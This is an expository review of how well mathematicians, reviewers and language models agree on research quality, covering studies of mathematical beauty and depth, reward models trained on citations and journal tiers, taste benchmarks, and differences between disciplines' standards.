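The British and Chinese mathematicians' scores correlated at 0.85. Since groups of 12 correlated at 0.72, two groups of 24 from the same country should correlate at about 0.84. The two countries therefore agreed as closely as two samples from one country would. With only 20 equations, however, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.65 to 0.94. Sa and colleagues argue that Chinese and Western mathematics have kept distinct traditions, which would make this agreement more impressive, but mathematicians in both countries learn many of the same famous equations.

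Familiarity may account for some of the agreement. Sa and colleagues did not ask which equations people already knew, but they cite an earlier study in which students rated familiar equations as more beautiful. Ratings of Euler's identity can't fully separate good taste from familiarity, because almost every mathematician has heard that it is beautiful. A stronger test would use correct results that none of the judges had seen.

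Mathematicians are also inconsistent in their own judgments. Sa and colleagues describe a brain-imaging study by Semir Zeki and others in which 15 mathematicians rated 60 equations twice, two or three weeks apart. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.61. The second round used only three categories, which probably lowered the correlation somewhat. Still, some of the disagreement between mathematicians probably comes from each one's own inconsistency.

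Narrower questions may produce more agreement. In *Mathematicians' assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) asked 38 mathematicians to compare proofs of the same proposition by how well they explained it, and found very high agreement. Sa concludes in a doctoral thesis that mathematicians and undergraduates generally agree about which objects are beautiful but seem to disagree about why. If so, their choices will be better training data than the reasons they give.

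Another approach is to tell raters what to look for. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), annotators compared proofs written by language models. Their instructions described an elegant proof as one that uses a clever trick, symmetry or another shortcut to avoid heavy calculation. If two proofs seemed similarly elegant, annotators were to favor the one with fewer moving parts. Such instructions should increase agreement, but part of that agreement would come from everyone applying the same definition. The instructions also treat simplicity as elegance, which many mathematicians' own descriptions of proofs don't support.

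### What mathematicians mean by "beautiful" and "good"

For *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, Inglis and Aberdein (2014) asked 255 mathematicians to think of a proof they had recently read and rate how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it. They then used factor analysis, which groups words whose ratings rise and fall together, and found four main dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, usefulness and precision. A fifth factor consisted mostly of words that hardly anyone used, such as "careless" and "flimsy".

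"Beautiful" correlated at 0.75 with "elegant" and 0.57 with "enlightening", but only 0.08 with "simple". This is evidence against the old idea that a beautiful proof is mainly a simple one. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that people still hold this idea because simple proofs are easier to remember when someone asks for an example of a beautiful proof.

Sa and colleagues nevertheless found that both British groups preferred shorter equations. For the mathematicians, ten extra characters lowered an equation's score by 0.89, which means it would get only 29% of the votes against an otherwise equally attractive equation. The two findings are compatible because a short equation is easy to take in at a glance, while calling a proof simple can mean that it is clear or that it is dull.

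This study shows how mathematicians use the words, but it can't show whether they would have agreed about any particular proof, because each of the 255 mathematicians chose their own. It also can't show that four dimensions are enough, because the five factors accounted for only 44.7% of the variation in the ratings.

The mathematician Terence Tao makes a stronger case that mathematical quality is complex. *What is good mathematics?* (2007) lists 21 qualities that can make a piece of mathematics good, including beauty, elegance, creativity, depth, strength and intuitiveness, and Tao says the list is incomplete. A result can do very well on some of these and badly on others. Tao doesn't try to combine them into a score. He observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to more good mathematics, often of another kind, and that experienced mathematicians develop a sense of when a result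 belongs to a larger story.

Inglis and Aberdein are not fully convinced by Tao, because students with little experience of how mathematics develops can also appreciate some proofs. But appreciating a finished proof is easier than foreseeing what it will lead to, so this objection is stronger against Tao's account of aesthetic judgement than against his account of which work will matter.

### Depth

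Depth is probably the quality on Tao's list closest to importance. According to Inglis and Aberdein, nine of the first eleven citations for the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics, described the winner or their work as "deep". In 2015, the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* devoted an issue to what mathematicians mean by "deep". In that issue, Andrew Arana examines Szemerédi's theorem, which is also Tao's main example. By this theorem, any set that contains a fixed proportion of the whole numbers, even one in a million, must contain evenly spaced sequences of every finite length, however irregular the set looks.

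On one account, the theorem is deep because of what it takes to prove it. Endre Szemerédi's original 1975 proof uses elementary tools but is extremely intricate, and later proofs used methods from quite different areas of mathematics. A short and easy proof would then show that the theorem was less deep than people thought. On another account, the theorem is deep because of its consequences. Ben Green and Tao used it to prove that the prime numbers also contain evenly spaced sequences of every length. If this account is right, nobody in 1975 could have been sure how deep the theorem was.

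A theorem's depth could also lie in the order it reveals. Szemerédi's theorem guarantees a regular pattern even in sets chosen to look as random as possible. A mathematician can recognise this order from the statement alone, before seeing a proof or any applications. This account of depth would be the most convenient for learning research taste, but it is also the hardest to measure.

Other articles in the issue treat depth differently. John Stillwell distinguishes historical depth, where generations of mathematicians contributed to a proof, from foundational depth, where a theorem supports a large theory. He also suggests that mathematical logic might make it possible to rank some theorems by logical depth. Marc Lange argues that one proof can be deeper than another because it better explains why the theorem is true. The physicist Roger Penrose, quoted in *Beauty in Mathematics*, says that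 depth has no value of its own. In his view, it matters because of the other things a result connects to, and their value is ultimately aesthetic.

The studies of mathematical beauty come close to measuring agreement about depth, but none measures it directly. Inglis and Aberdein's 255 mathematicians rated "deep" much as they rated "beautiful", "ingenious" and "profound". "Deep" and "beautiful" had a correlation of 0.53, so the words overlap without meaning the same thing. The study of a single proof included "profound" among its four aesthetic adjectives but combined the ratings for all four. Mejía Ramos and colleagues' result is encouraging if Lange is right that depth can come from explanation, but it covers proofs of one proposition, and choosing research usually means comparing different theorems. Sa and colleagues' method would work for depth with very little change, by showing mathematicians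 two theorems and asking which is deeper.

### Does beauty indicate truth or fruitfulness?

Beauty can't be evidence that a proof is correct, because an argument has to be correct to count as a proof. But it could help mathematicians choose which conjectures to pursue, or physicists choose among untested theories. The physicist Paul Dirac thought that a truly beautiful theory was bound to describe important phenomena well.

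In *Beauty and Revolution in Science* (1996), the philosopher James McAllister argues that scientists gradually come to find beautiful whatever properties successful theories have had, and then prefer new theories with those properties. Their sense of beauty is a useful guide while those properties continue to accompany success, but a bad one when the next successful theory looks unfamiliar, as Kepler's ellipses did to astronomers who expected planets to move in circles. On this account, scientists' taste is trained on past results much as a reward model is, and is similarly unreliable on unfamiliar cases.

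The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues in *Lost in Math* (2018) that standards of beauty have led researchers in fundamental physics to spend decades on ideas with little evidence behind them. Many theorists favored supersymmetry partly because it was elegant and partly because it was "natural", meaning that it avoided precise coincidences between unrelated numbers. They expected the Large Hadron Collider to find the new particles that supersymmetry predicted, but it hasn't found them.

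Defenders of naturalness reply that it is more than a matter of beauty and that similar reasoning has succeeded before. In 1974, Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee estimated the mass of the charm quark from the behaviour of other particles, shortly before experimenters found it. Theorists also need some way to choose among ideas when there isn't yet enough experimental evidence to decide between them, which justifies using judgement but doesn't show that they should judge by beauty.

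The charm quark and supersymmetry can't show how reliably beauty predicts a theory's success. Successful theories become famous and scientists learn to admire them, while beautiful failures are easily forgotten. A fair test would need beauty ratings made before the outcome was known, including ratings of theories that physicists found ugly. Inglis and Aberdein's data have a similar problem. "Beautiful" correlated at 0.35 with "fruitful", but each person gave both ratings at the same time, and nobody checked what each proof had led to.

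### Learning what is interesting

Computer systems that look for new mathematics need some way to decide which results to keep. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models make this judgement as people do. They asked 63 online participants to rate competition problems from 0 to 100 and compared the average ratings with those of 12 models. The models' averages explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's averages, while the averages from one half of the participants explained 72% of the variation in the other half's. The best models therefore predicted the group's average ratings about as well as another group of people would.

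The models matched the variety of people's opinions less well. For each problem, most models' ratings had a much narrower or otherwise different spread than people's, although combining several models helped. The reasoning models also rated problems as interesting almost exactly when they rated them as difficult, while people separated the two more. When the team asked 48 contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad what makes a problem interesting, the contestants' answers on each criterion ranged from unimportant to very important, but most models kept giving the same one or two answers.

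The results were more worrying for anyone building a reward when language models wrote the problems. Participants found many of these problems interesting, but no model predicted their ratings well. The highest correlation was 0.34, and with so few problems even that could have been chance. Success at judging human-written problems did not carry over to model-written ones, which are what a policy would produce. The participants in this part were not research mathematicians, so the result may be different for experts.

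In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a measure of interestingness without human ratings. Their system starts with a few definitions and combines them into new concepts and conjectures. A short program scores each new concept, and the scores determine what the system develops next. A language model repeatedly rewrites the scoring programs that perform best. In the number theory experiments, the system earned one point whenever it rediscovered one of 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a textbook.

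Starting from basic arithmetic, random choices rediscovered an average of 4.4 textbook items in a one-minute run. The best scoring rule from an older, hand-built system found 8.6. The evolved programs found 22 to 24, including powers and prime numbers. But one of the best programs gave too much weight to equality, which led to many redundant or empty statements. The reward also gives no credit for a valuable idea that isn't in the textbook. The learned score is good at finding mathematics that people already value, which may differ from finding something new.

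In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) used mathematicians' own choices instead. Most of the data came from Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics. Gangloff looked at which theorems its contributors marked as main results, which appeared on lists of important theorems, and which had been given names, then used a simple model to predict these choices from properties such as the length of a theorem's proof and the chain of earlier results it depends on. Given one chosen theorem and one other theorem from the same subfield, the model ranked the chosen one higher 78% to 83% of the time.

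One set of weights worked almost as well for all three kinds of choice as weights fitted to each kind separately. It favored theorems whose proofs were long compared with their statements, depended on long chains of earlier results and drew on several subfields. These features resemble some of what philosophers mean by depth. Individual authors also had stable preferences of their own, but these were small compared with what they shared.

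This is good evidence that mathematicians single out similar kinds of theorems, but much weaker evidence that they would choose the same ones. For any two of the three sets, at most a tenth of the theorems in either one were also in the other, though some difference is to be expected because the sets serve different purposes. The trained model also had trouble with fine distinctions. Gangloff had a language model write duller variants of theorems that mathematicians had singled out, such as special cases and weaker versions. Without clues from the surrounding text, the trained model picked the original only 33% of the time, compared with 21% for random guessing, and this small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant it hadn't trained on.

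## Can a model learn which work a research community will value?

Gangloff's small model learned mathematicians' choices from a few measurable properties of each theorem. Language models can learn from the text of the research instead, and two groups have trained them on how published papers were received. Tong and colleagues used citation counts, and Gong and colleagues used the standing of the journal that accepted each paper. Both groups' models predict reception better than most models without this training. They are useful for forecasting, but they may not recognise good research, because fashionable topics and familiar kinds of paper also tend to do well.

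### Learning from citations

To build their reward model, Scientific Judge, Tong and colleagues started with 2.1 million preprints (papers that scientists post online, often before a journal has accepted them), all from 2024 or earlier. They paired papers from the same narrow subject category with similar dates, since older papers have had more time to collect citations. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least eight citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 12 citations qualifies, but one with 100 and 80 doesn't. Of the resulting 720,341 pairs, 83% are in physics and about 10% in computer science.

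The model sees the title, abstract and date of both papers. It answers eight times for each pair, and GRPO compares each answer's reward, 1 or 0, with the average for that pair. If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns almost nothing from the pair. The reasoning earns no reward of its own, so a bad argument that leads to the right paper is rewarded as much as a good one.

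For the main test, Tong and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of papers that the model had not trained on. The papers in each pair differed by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the more-cited paper's total, a wider gap than in training. They showed the model each pair in both orders and counted an answer only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always picked the first paper would score 0%. The smallest untrained model scored 5.3%, so its choices must have depended heavily on the order.

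The table gives the results for the largest Qwen3 model they trained, an open model with 30 billion parameters.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with no special training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The trained model scored 1.1 points higher, a difference of 11 pairs in 1,000 that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, by 87.5% to 83.5%, while the trained model did better in mathematics and physics. So it is safer to say that training brought a fairly small open model level with a frontier model. Larger models and more data both improved accuracy. In one model family, accuracy after training rose from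 61.9% at 1.5 billion parameters to 81.5% at 32 billion.

The strict scoring makes the gain from training harder to interpret. Before training, the 30-billion-parameter model failed on 30.3% of the pairs in the main test, either by picking the wrong paper in both orders or by changing its answer when the order changed. If every failure was of the second kind, it was right half the time on those pairs, and its ordinary accuracy was already about 85%. Training may therefore have partly taught it to answer consistently. A reward model needs to do that, but it is a different skill from predicting which papers will matter.

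Hindsight is another problem with the main test. In one example, the trained model correctly preferred a 2015 paper on a type of quantum algorithm, but its reasoning mentioned that many laboratories had since implemented the method and that thousands of papers cited it. The model must have learned this from text written years after the paper, so its correct answer is not evidence of foresight.

The 2025 papers are a better test. Tong and colleagues separately checked the 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, which the untrained Qwen3 model couldn't have read because it was released earlier. Training still raised accuracy on these pairs from 69.6% to 81.4%, so it did improve forecasting, though only over a short period. The citation counts date from July 2026, when the 2025 papers were about seven to nineteen months old. A model could do well on such a test by knowing which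 topics were already popular.

Accuracy on the review scores looks especially impressive because human reviewers agree so poorly. Two reviewers' scores for the same NeurIPS paper correlate at only about 0.3. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two people with correlation r will agree on a random pair of papers with probability

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is about 60% for r = 0.3. But the 611 ICLR pairs were far from random. Tong and colleagues first discarded papers whose reviewers were less confident or disagreed more, then took papers only from the top and bottom tenths by average score. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. In one pair, a theoretical study of neural networks faced a paper about building a list of emotional words in Amharic that reviewers had given the lowest possible score. Most human reviewers would presumably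 get such pairs right too.

Two further tests reduce the influence of authors and topics. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers came from the same computer science professor, three-month period and subject category. For the second, Tong and colleagues used a text-comparison model to create 245 pairs of papers on similar topics. Training improved the two Qwen3 models by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these tests, so the judge must have learned something besides famous names and broad subject areas. It could still be using differences within a topic, such as whether a paper offers a widely usable tool or follows the latest trend.

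### Learning from journals

Gong and colleagues object to citations because they accumulate over years and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. A decision to publish comes earlier and is closer to a judgement of the work itself. Journals have biases too, but their decisions are plentiful and easy to collect.

The main study, by Gong and colleagues, is in management. The team's experts sorted 19 journals into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited", and each pitch received its journal's tier. The training set had 4,479 pitches. The test set had the 120 pitches that the team's human panels had rated, 30 from each tier, all from articles published after June 2025.

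Their training method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model reads a pitch and gives a probability to each of the four labels. Training then reduces the loss

loss = −log P(correct tier | pitch)

The loss is 0.92 if the model gives the correct tier a probability of 40%, and 2.30 if it gives it 10%, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The model writes no reasoning. Fine-tuning the smallest model took about an hour on one GPU.

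That smallest model, Qwen3-4B, was also the most accurate. It identified the right tier for 59.2% of the pitches, compared with 25% for random guessing and 41.6% for the majority vote of the editors and board members. The other three fine-tuned models scored between 55.0% and 58.3%. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 38.8%. Fine-tuned models also beat untrained ones in each of the seven other social sciences that Gong and colleagues tested.

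The comparison with the experts isn't entirely fair, because Gong and colleagues asked them how good each idea was, then scored each rating as a guess at the journal's tier. An expert who found an idea from a top journal dull was marked wrong. The fine-tuned models had also seen thousands of examples of which papers appeared in which tier. The models are clearly better at predicting journal tiers, but the experts may still be better judges of the ideas.

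Frontier models compare better with fine-tuned ones when they choose between two pitches than when they sort pitches into four tiers. In the four-tier test, Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier, and six of the eleven models never used the lowest one. These models may order pitches sensibly but place the boundaries between tiers badly, as the human experts did. When Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches from different tiers and asked which was better, the untrained models scored between 74% and 79%. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4.1's score from 76.0% to 84.3%, a real improvement but a much smaller one than the four-tier scores suggest. The untrained models were already good at ranking, and much of the extra benefit in the four-tier test came from learning the journals' standards.

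Those standards change. A model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent pitches, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent papers. The model trained on older papers predicted "exceptional" about 50% too often, perhaps because top journals have since become more selective.

### Knowing when it is right

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence are correct. To measure this, Gong and colleagues sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence. They took the difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin and averaged these differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

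calibration error = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. A fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano had an average error of 0.092 across the eight fields, compared with 0.626 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 was right about 32% of the time but roughly 95% confident.

Accurate models weren't always well calibrated. Qwen3-4B was the most accurate model in management but had a calibration error of 0.358 there, the worst of the fine-tuned models. But all the fine-tuned models were more confident on average when they were right. On the tenth of pitches where they were most confident, which is only 12 to 20 pitches in each test set, their accuracy averaged 94.6% across fields. Their confidence could therefore help a funder or a laboratory decide which ideas need an expert's attention.

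A model can be well calibrated using only surface patterns, so calibration doesn't show that the models have learned real judgement, although Gong and colleagues present it as evidence that they have. Suppose that 80% of the pitches about corporate strategy came from top journals. A model that noticed only the topic, and gave every such pitch an 80% chance of being "exceptional", would be perfectly calibrated on those pitches. Calibration shows how far a user can trust a prediction, whatever the prediction is based on.

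### Why did trained reasoning do worse?

Gong and colleagues also trained models to reason about a pitch before choosing a tier, using a variant of the method behind Scientific Judge. These models reached only 40.3% in management. Gong and colleagues suggest that taste is partly tacit, meaning that experts can exercise it without being able to say how. For this reason, they think a model learns taste better from examples than by explaining its reasons. They cite psychological research in which people made worse judgements when they explained them. GPT-5.5 didn't benefit from extra reasoning either, scoring 31.2% with it and 32.3% without it.

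There are more ordinary explanations. Fine-tuning shows the model the correct tier for every pitch, while reinforcement learning mostly just scores the model's own guesses. The reward also differed slightly from the test, which counted only exact matches. In training, an exact match earned 1, a neighbouring tier 0.3 and anything further away 0. A model that couldn't distinguish the tiers would average 0.40 by naming a middle tier and 0.325 by naming the top or bottom one, so training encouraged cautious answers.

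Scientific Judge also shows that reasoning models can learn from community signals, at least when they have a simpler choice to make and about 160 times as many examples as in the management study. The management result is good evidence that direct fine-tuning was the better method for a few thousand labelled pitches. Testing whether reasoning generally makes models worse at judging taste would require training both kinds of model on the same data with the same reward.

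### How well do untrained models do?

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models on the 92 pairs of AI safety proposals in their TASTE benchmark. Other researchers agree with the benchmark's labels about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%. The other models all scored within sampling error of the 50% expected from guessing, and the lowest scored about 41%.

Even the 60% is weak evidence by itself. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, and if 19 people answered by flipping coins, the highest score would average about 60%. Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning is better evidence. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort when it compared pairs, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

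Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. Despite instructions to ignore this, it seemed to drive their choice in 42% of pairs written for the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on those pairs rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. Showing the models examples of researchers' preferences had mixed results. Some models used them to infer which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of judging the proposal.

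TASTE may also be unusually hard for models, because most of the proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 rated poorly never reached the researchers. This probably removed many of the pairs that would have been easy for a model.

Results on other tests are mixed. In *TastyBench*, models from late 2025 were quite bad at predicting how quickly papers would collect citations, whereas GPT-5.4 did well on Tong and colleagues' pairs. Much of the difference may come from the wide citation gaps in those pairs and the use of a newer model. *TastyBench* also suggests that citation speed is probably a poor measure of taste. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a narrower skill, whether a model can tell that a proposed method is unsound before time and computing power are used on it. Its 1,099 proposals were rebuilt from ICLR submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. Models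 tend to rate unsound ideas as sound, according to a summary of this work in *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

*The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) compares ten models across six disciplines with an index that combines seven measures of a paper. Models generally did better when they could look up bibliographic data. These lookups could help a librarian find important papers, but they are of little use for a new proposal, which has no bibliographic record yet.

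### Proposing what a community will pursue

Zhong and colleagues test whether models propose the kind of research that people go on to do. They gave six models the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and collected more than 90,000 proposals. They compared these with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

To compare ideas, Zhong and colleagues had a language model summarise each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model judged whether a proposal and a paper matched under each heading. Rare matches count for more, according to

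weight = −log₂(share of human papers that match another human paper)

Among human papers on machine learning systems, for instance, 28.3% share a problem with another paper, but only 4.0% share an approach. Because shared approaches are rarer, matching one has a weight of 4.6, compared with 1.8 for matching a problem. A group of proposals scores well if it covers a large weighted share of what the human papers contain.

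The models reached about 26% of the human level for the literature they cited and only 18% for ideas. Human papers cover only 11% to 14% of one another's ideas by this measure, so the models' coverage was about 2%. The human papers also had an advantage in number, with at least 1,136 in each area, while a group of proposals usually had only 300. When Zhong and colleagues increased two models' output to match the number of human papers, coverage rose slowly and levelled off far below the human level. The models chose many of the same tasks and methods as people but seldom combined them in the same way.

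A low score could mean that the models had bad taste or that they had good ideas nobody else was pursuing. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking 11 reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 human papers without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, the proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers 49. The gap was much larger for expected success, where proposals averaged 50 and papers 71, and small for presentation. Proposals without a human counterpart scored 47 for expected success, compared with 54 for those with one. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas, not overlooked opportunities.

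That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. The two kinds of proposal had similar average overall ratings, 38 and 39, each based on only 48 documents. Reviewers also judged 86% of the proposals to be AI-generated and may have rated those lower as a result. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, and stronger models might do better.

Resemblance to human work is a poor guide to quality. A reward based on it would have favoured Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, which matched the most human ideas but got by far the lowest ratings from reviewers. One possible reason is that vague proposals are easier to match.

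### Why the scores can't be compared

The table shows why it would be a mistake to rank these results and conclude that models have nearly mastered citation prediction but can hardly judge safety research.

| Test | What counts as right | Random guessing | Best untrained model | Best trained model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | The more cited paper, in both orders | 25% | 81.6% | 82.7% | Not tested |
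| Journal tiers | One of four tiers | 25% | 38.8% | 59.2% | 41.6% |
| Journal pairs | The pitch from the higher tier | 50% | 78.7% | 84.3% | Not tested |
| Safety proposals | The proposal a researcher preferred | 50% | 60% | Not tested | 77% |

The two rows about journals use the same management papers. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored 55.0% when it had to name one of four tiers and 84.3% when it had to pick which of two pitches came from a better journal. The scores differ because naming the exact tier is harder, not because the model's taste changed.

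Subtracting the score for random guessing doesn't solve the problem, because the tests also differ in how far apart the items are. In the journal pairs, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was right 78.7% of the time when the two pitches came from neighbouring tiers and 90% when they were further apart, so its overall score could fall anywhere in that range depending on the mix of pairs. Tong and colleagues' main test leaves out every pair within 32 citations of each other, and TASTE leaves out pairs that the researcher scored less than two points apart, but citations can't be converted into points on a researcher's scale.

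The labels differ in reliability too. Anyone who counts a paper's citations will get roughly the same number, so a perfect forecaster could score close to 100%. Researchers disagree about safety proposals, so a model that judged them as well as another researcher would score only about 77%. Journal tiers fall somewhere in between. A good idea can end up in a minor journal because it was carried out badly, which the pitch doesn't show.

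### Quality, popularity or style?

Each test gives some reason to think that the models rely on more than quality. In Tong and colleagues' published examples, Scientific Judge often gives popularity as a reason for its choice. It correctly predicted more citations for a technical report from Google, pointing to the company's "brand power". It also chose a report on training a language model over a paper with formal proofs, on the grounds that the proofs, though "rigorous and valuable", were in a niche area. These are selected examples, and a model's written reasons may not determine its answer. But training a model only to predict citations rewards it for learning about brands and trends, since they do attract citations.

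The way Tong and colleagues chose the pairs makes this more likely. A subject category can contain both a popular topic and a quiet one, and papers on the two often differ widely in citations. By keeping only pairs with wide citation gaps, they removed many of the pairs in which topic and visibility were about equal and the difference in citations would have depended on quality.

The result on online attention also fits the popularity explanation. Training the judge on citations raised its accuracy at predicting Altmetric scores by 8.2 points. Altmetric counts mentions in news, social media, blogs, patents and policy documents, and doesn't try to measure scientific quality. The gain shows that what the judge learned helps predict publicity, but it isn't independent evidence that the judge recognises good science. The judge may still take quality into account, since good work can attract both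 citations and news coverage.

Gong and colleagues meant to leave methods and results out of their pitches, but some methods remain. One example pitch describes an experiment comparing gaming with volleyball on job applicants' CVs, and another mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners. If some journals favour certain designs, such details help a model guess the tier.

A pitch's topic may be an even stronger clue to its tier. The top management tier includes a strategy journal, while the leadership journal is in the third tier. A model could therefore improve its score by learning that strategy pitches usually belong higher than leadership pitches, without assessing any of them. Gong and colleagues reply that untrained models would have done better if surface clues were enough. But an untrained model doesn't know how this particular team sorted the journals, and a model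 can learn that from fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues also found that frontier models started matching pitches to journals by topic and style when the instructions mentioned lists of journals, so the pitches do contain such clues.

Shortening the pitches to two or three sentences removed some of the details and framing, though the short versions still revealed the topic. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so most of what it had learned didn't depend on the details or the way the pitch presented its contribution. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The two models had evidently learned different things, even though they scored similarly on the full pitches.

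TASTE comes closest to holding topic and style constant, because one model wrote all its proposals in the same format and in one field. Frontier models did little better than chance on it. This may be because much of their success elsewhere comes from topic and style, but noisy labels and the way the proposals were chosen could also explain the result.

Popularity can still be a useful signal. Scientists often crowd into a topic because it is promising, and a researcher who sees that early has good taste. The tests so far can't separate early insight from following the crowd, because most of the popular topics in 2025 were already popular in 2024. A better test would use pairs in which the signals conflict, such as a paper that reviewers admired but few people cited and one that reviewers disliked but many people cited. Another option is to label ideas by experimental results instead of by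 how readers receive them. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes models that learn to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark.

The distinction matters most when the model serves as a reward. If a policy writes several follow-ups to the same paper, they will have similar topics and a nearly identical style, so the reward model has to choose between them using whatever else it has learned. Among Tong and colleagues' citation results, the topic-matched pairs come closest to testing this, but even in those pairs the two papers differ by at least 32 citations.

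## How much does taste differ between fields?

Gong and colleagues trained a separate model for each of eight social sciences, while Tong and colleagues trained one model on physics, computer science, mathematics and several smaller fields. A single model makes sense only if researchers in different fields value much the same things. Interviews with people who judge proposals from several disciplines suggest that the disciplines' standards overlap but are far from identical.

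### What funding panels look for

For *How Professors Think* (2009), the sociologist Michèle Lamont studied twelve American funding panels in the humanities and social sciences, drawing on 81 interviews with panelists and programme officers. Originality was one of the panels' formal criteria, but people meant different things by it. In *How Quality Is Recognized by Peer Review Panels* (2016), Lamont and Guetzkow sort 217 remarks about originality by what the speaker found original.

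| What was original | Humanities | History | Social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | 33% | 43% | 18% |
| Data | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Theory | 18% | 18% | 19% |
| Topic | 15% | 10% | 19% |
| Method | 4% | 8% | 27% |
| Neglected period or region | 6% | 5% | 7% |
| Results | 3% | 7% | 3% |

Historians and humanities scholars most often mentioned an original approach, meaning a new way of framing a problem, such as a feminist reading of Albert Camus. Social scientists most often praised a new method. The groups could also mean different things by the same word. Original "data" usually meant a quantitative dataset to a social scientist, archival documents to a historian, and texts, paintings or music to a humanities scholar.

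Lamont and Guetzkow's statistical test treats the remarks as independent, although one person could make several, so it somewhat overstates how certain the differences are. The differences are also a matter of degree, since the distributions of remarks across categories in the humanities and the social sciences overlap by about 70%.

Panels still have to choose between a history proposal and one in economics. *Beyond blind faith* (Lamont, Mallard and Guetzkow) finds that panelists respect each discipline's authority over its own work, defer to expertise and accept a variety of methods. A panel can therefore agree on its awards without agreeing on a standard. If the historian and the economist defer to each other, each field's standards decide its own awards. A reward model trained on the panel's decisions might learn both standards, but it would get little guidance on how to compare the two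 fields.

Deference doesn't always work. In an interview quoted in Harry's *Michèle Lamont on Philosophers* (2009), Lamont says that programme officers see philosophy as a "problem discipline" and that philosophers don't believe outsiders are qualified to evaluate their work. Interdisciplinary proposals have the opposite problem, because no single discipline has authority over them. HuffPost's *A Fairness Doctrine For Academia* reports that panelists lack agreed standards for such work.

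Taste may be more uniform in the natural sciences. Lamont and Katri Huutoniemi compared the American panels with four Academy of Finland panels covering social science and environmental research. Science panels cared more about applying consistent criteria and keeping personal taste out of the decision. Lamont and Guetzkow suggest that scientists may share more indicators of quality. But the panels also differed in other ways, such as whether they rated or ranked proposals and whether they made the final decision, so the field may not account for the whole difference.

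### Shared values, different weights

Similar differences exist within mathematics. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers contrasts theory-builders, who solve problems to understand mathematics better, with problem-solvers, who want to understand mathematics so they can solve problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both aims but lean towards one. Gowers gives Michael Atiyah as an example of a theory-builder and Paul Erdős as an example of a problem-solver.

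Theory-builders sometimes dismiss combinatorics, the mathematics of finite arrangements, as a collection of unrelated problems. Gowers replies that general principles connect these problems, though nobody states the principles as theorems. One is that when the best arrangement has to be spread out evenly, a random arrangement is often nearly as good. An outsider who looks only for big theorems will miss this structure. Gangloff's model might miss it too, because it favors theorems that depend on long chains of earlier results, whereas work in combinatorics often influences later work through its techniques.

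Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, explained how people can share standards and still disagree. His 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five qualities that scientists want in a theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argues that these work as values that influence a choice, not as rules that determine it.

Scientists can apply the same value, such as simplicity, differently. Copernicus's astronomy was no simpler than Ptolemy's for calculating a planet's position, but it was simpler for explaining why planets sometimes appear to move backwards, because it needed fewer circles. Values can also conflict, and scientists then have to decide how much each one matters.

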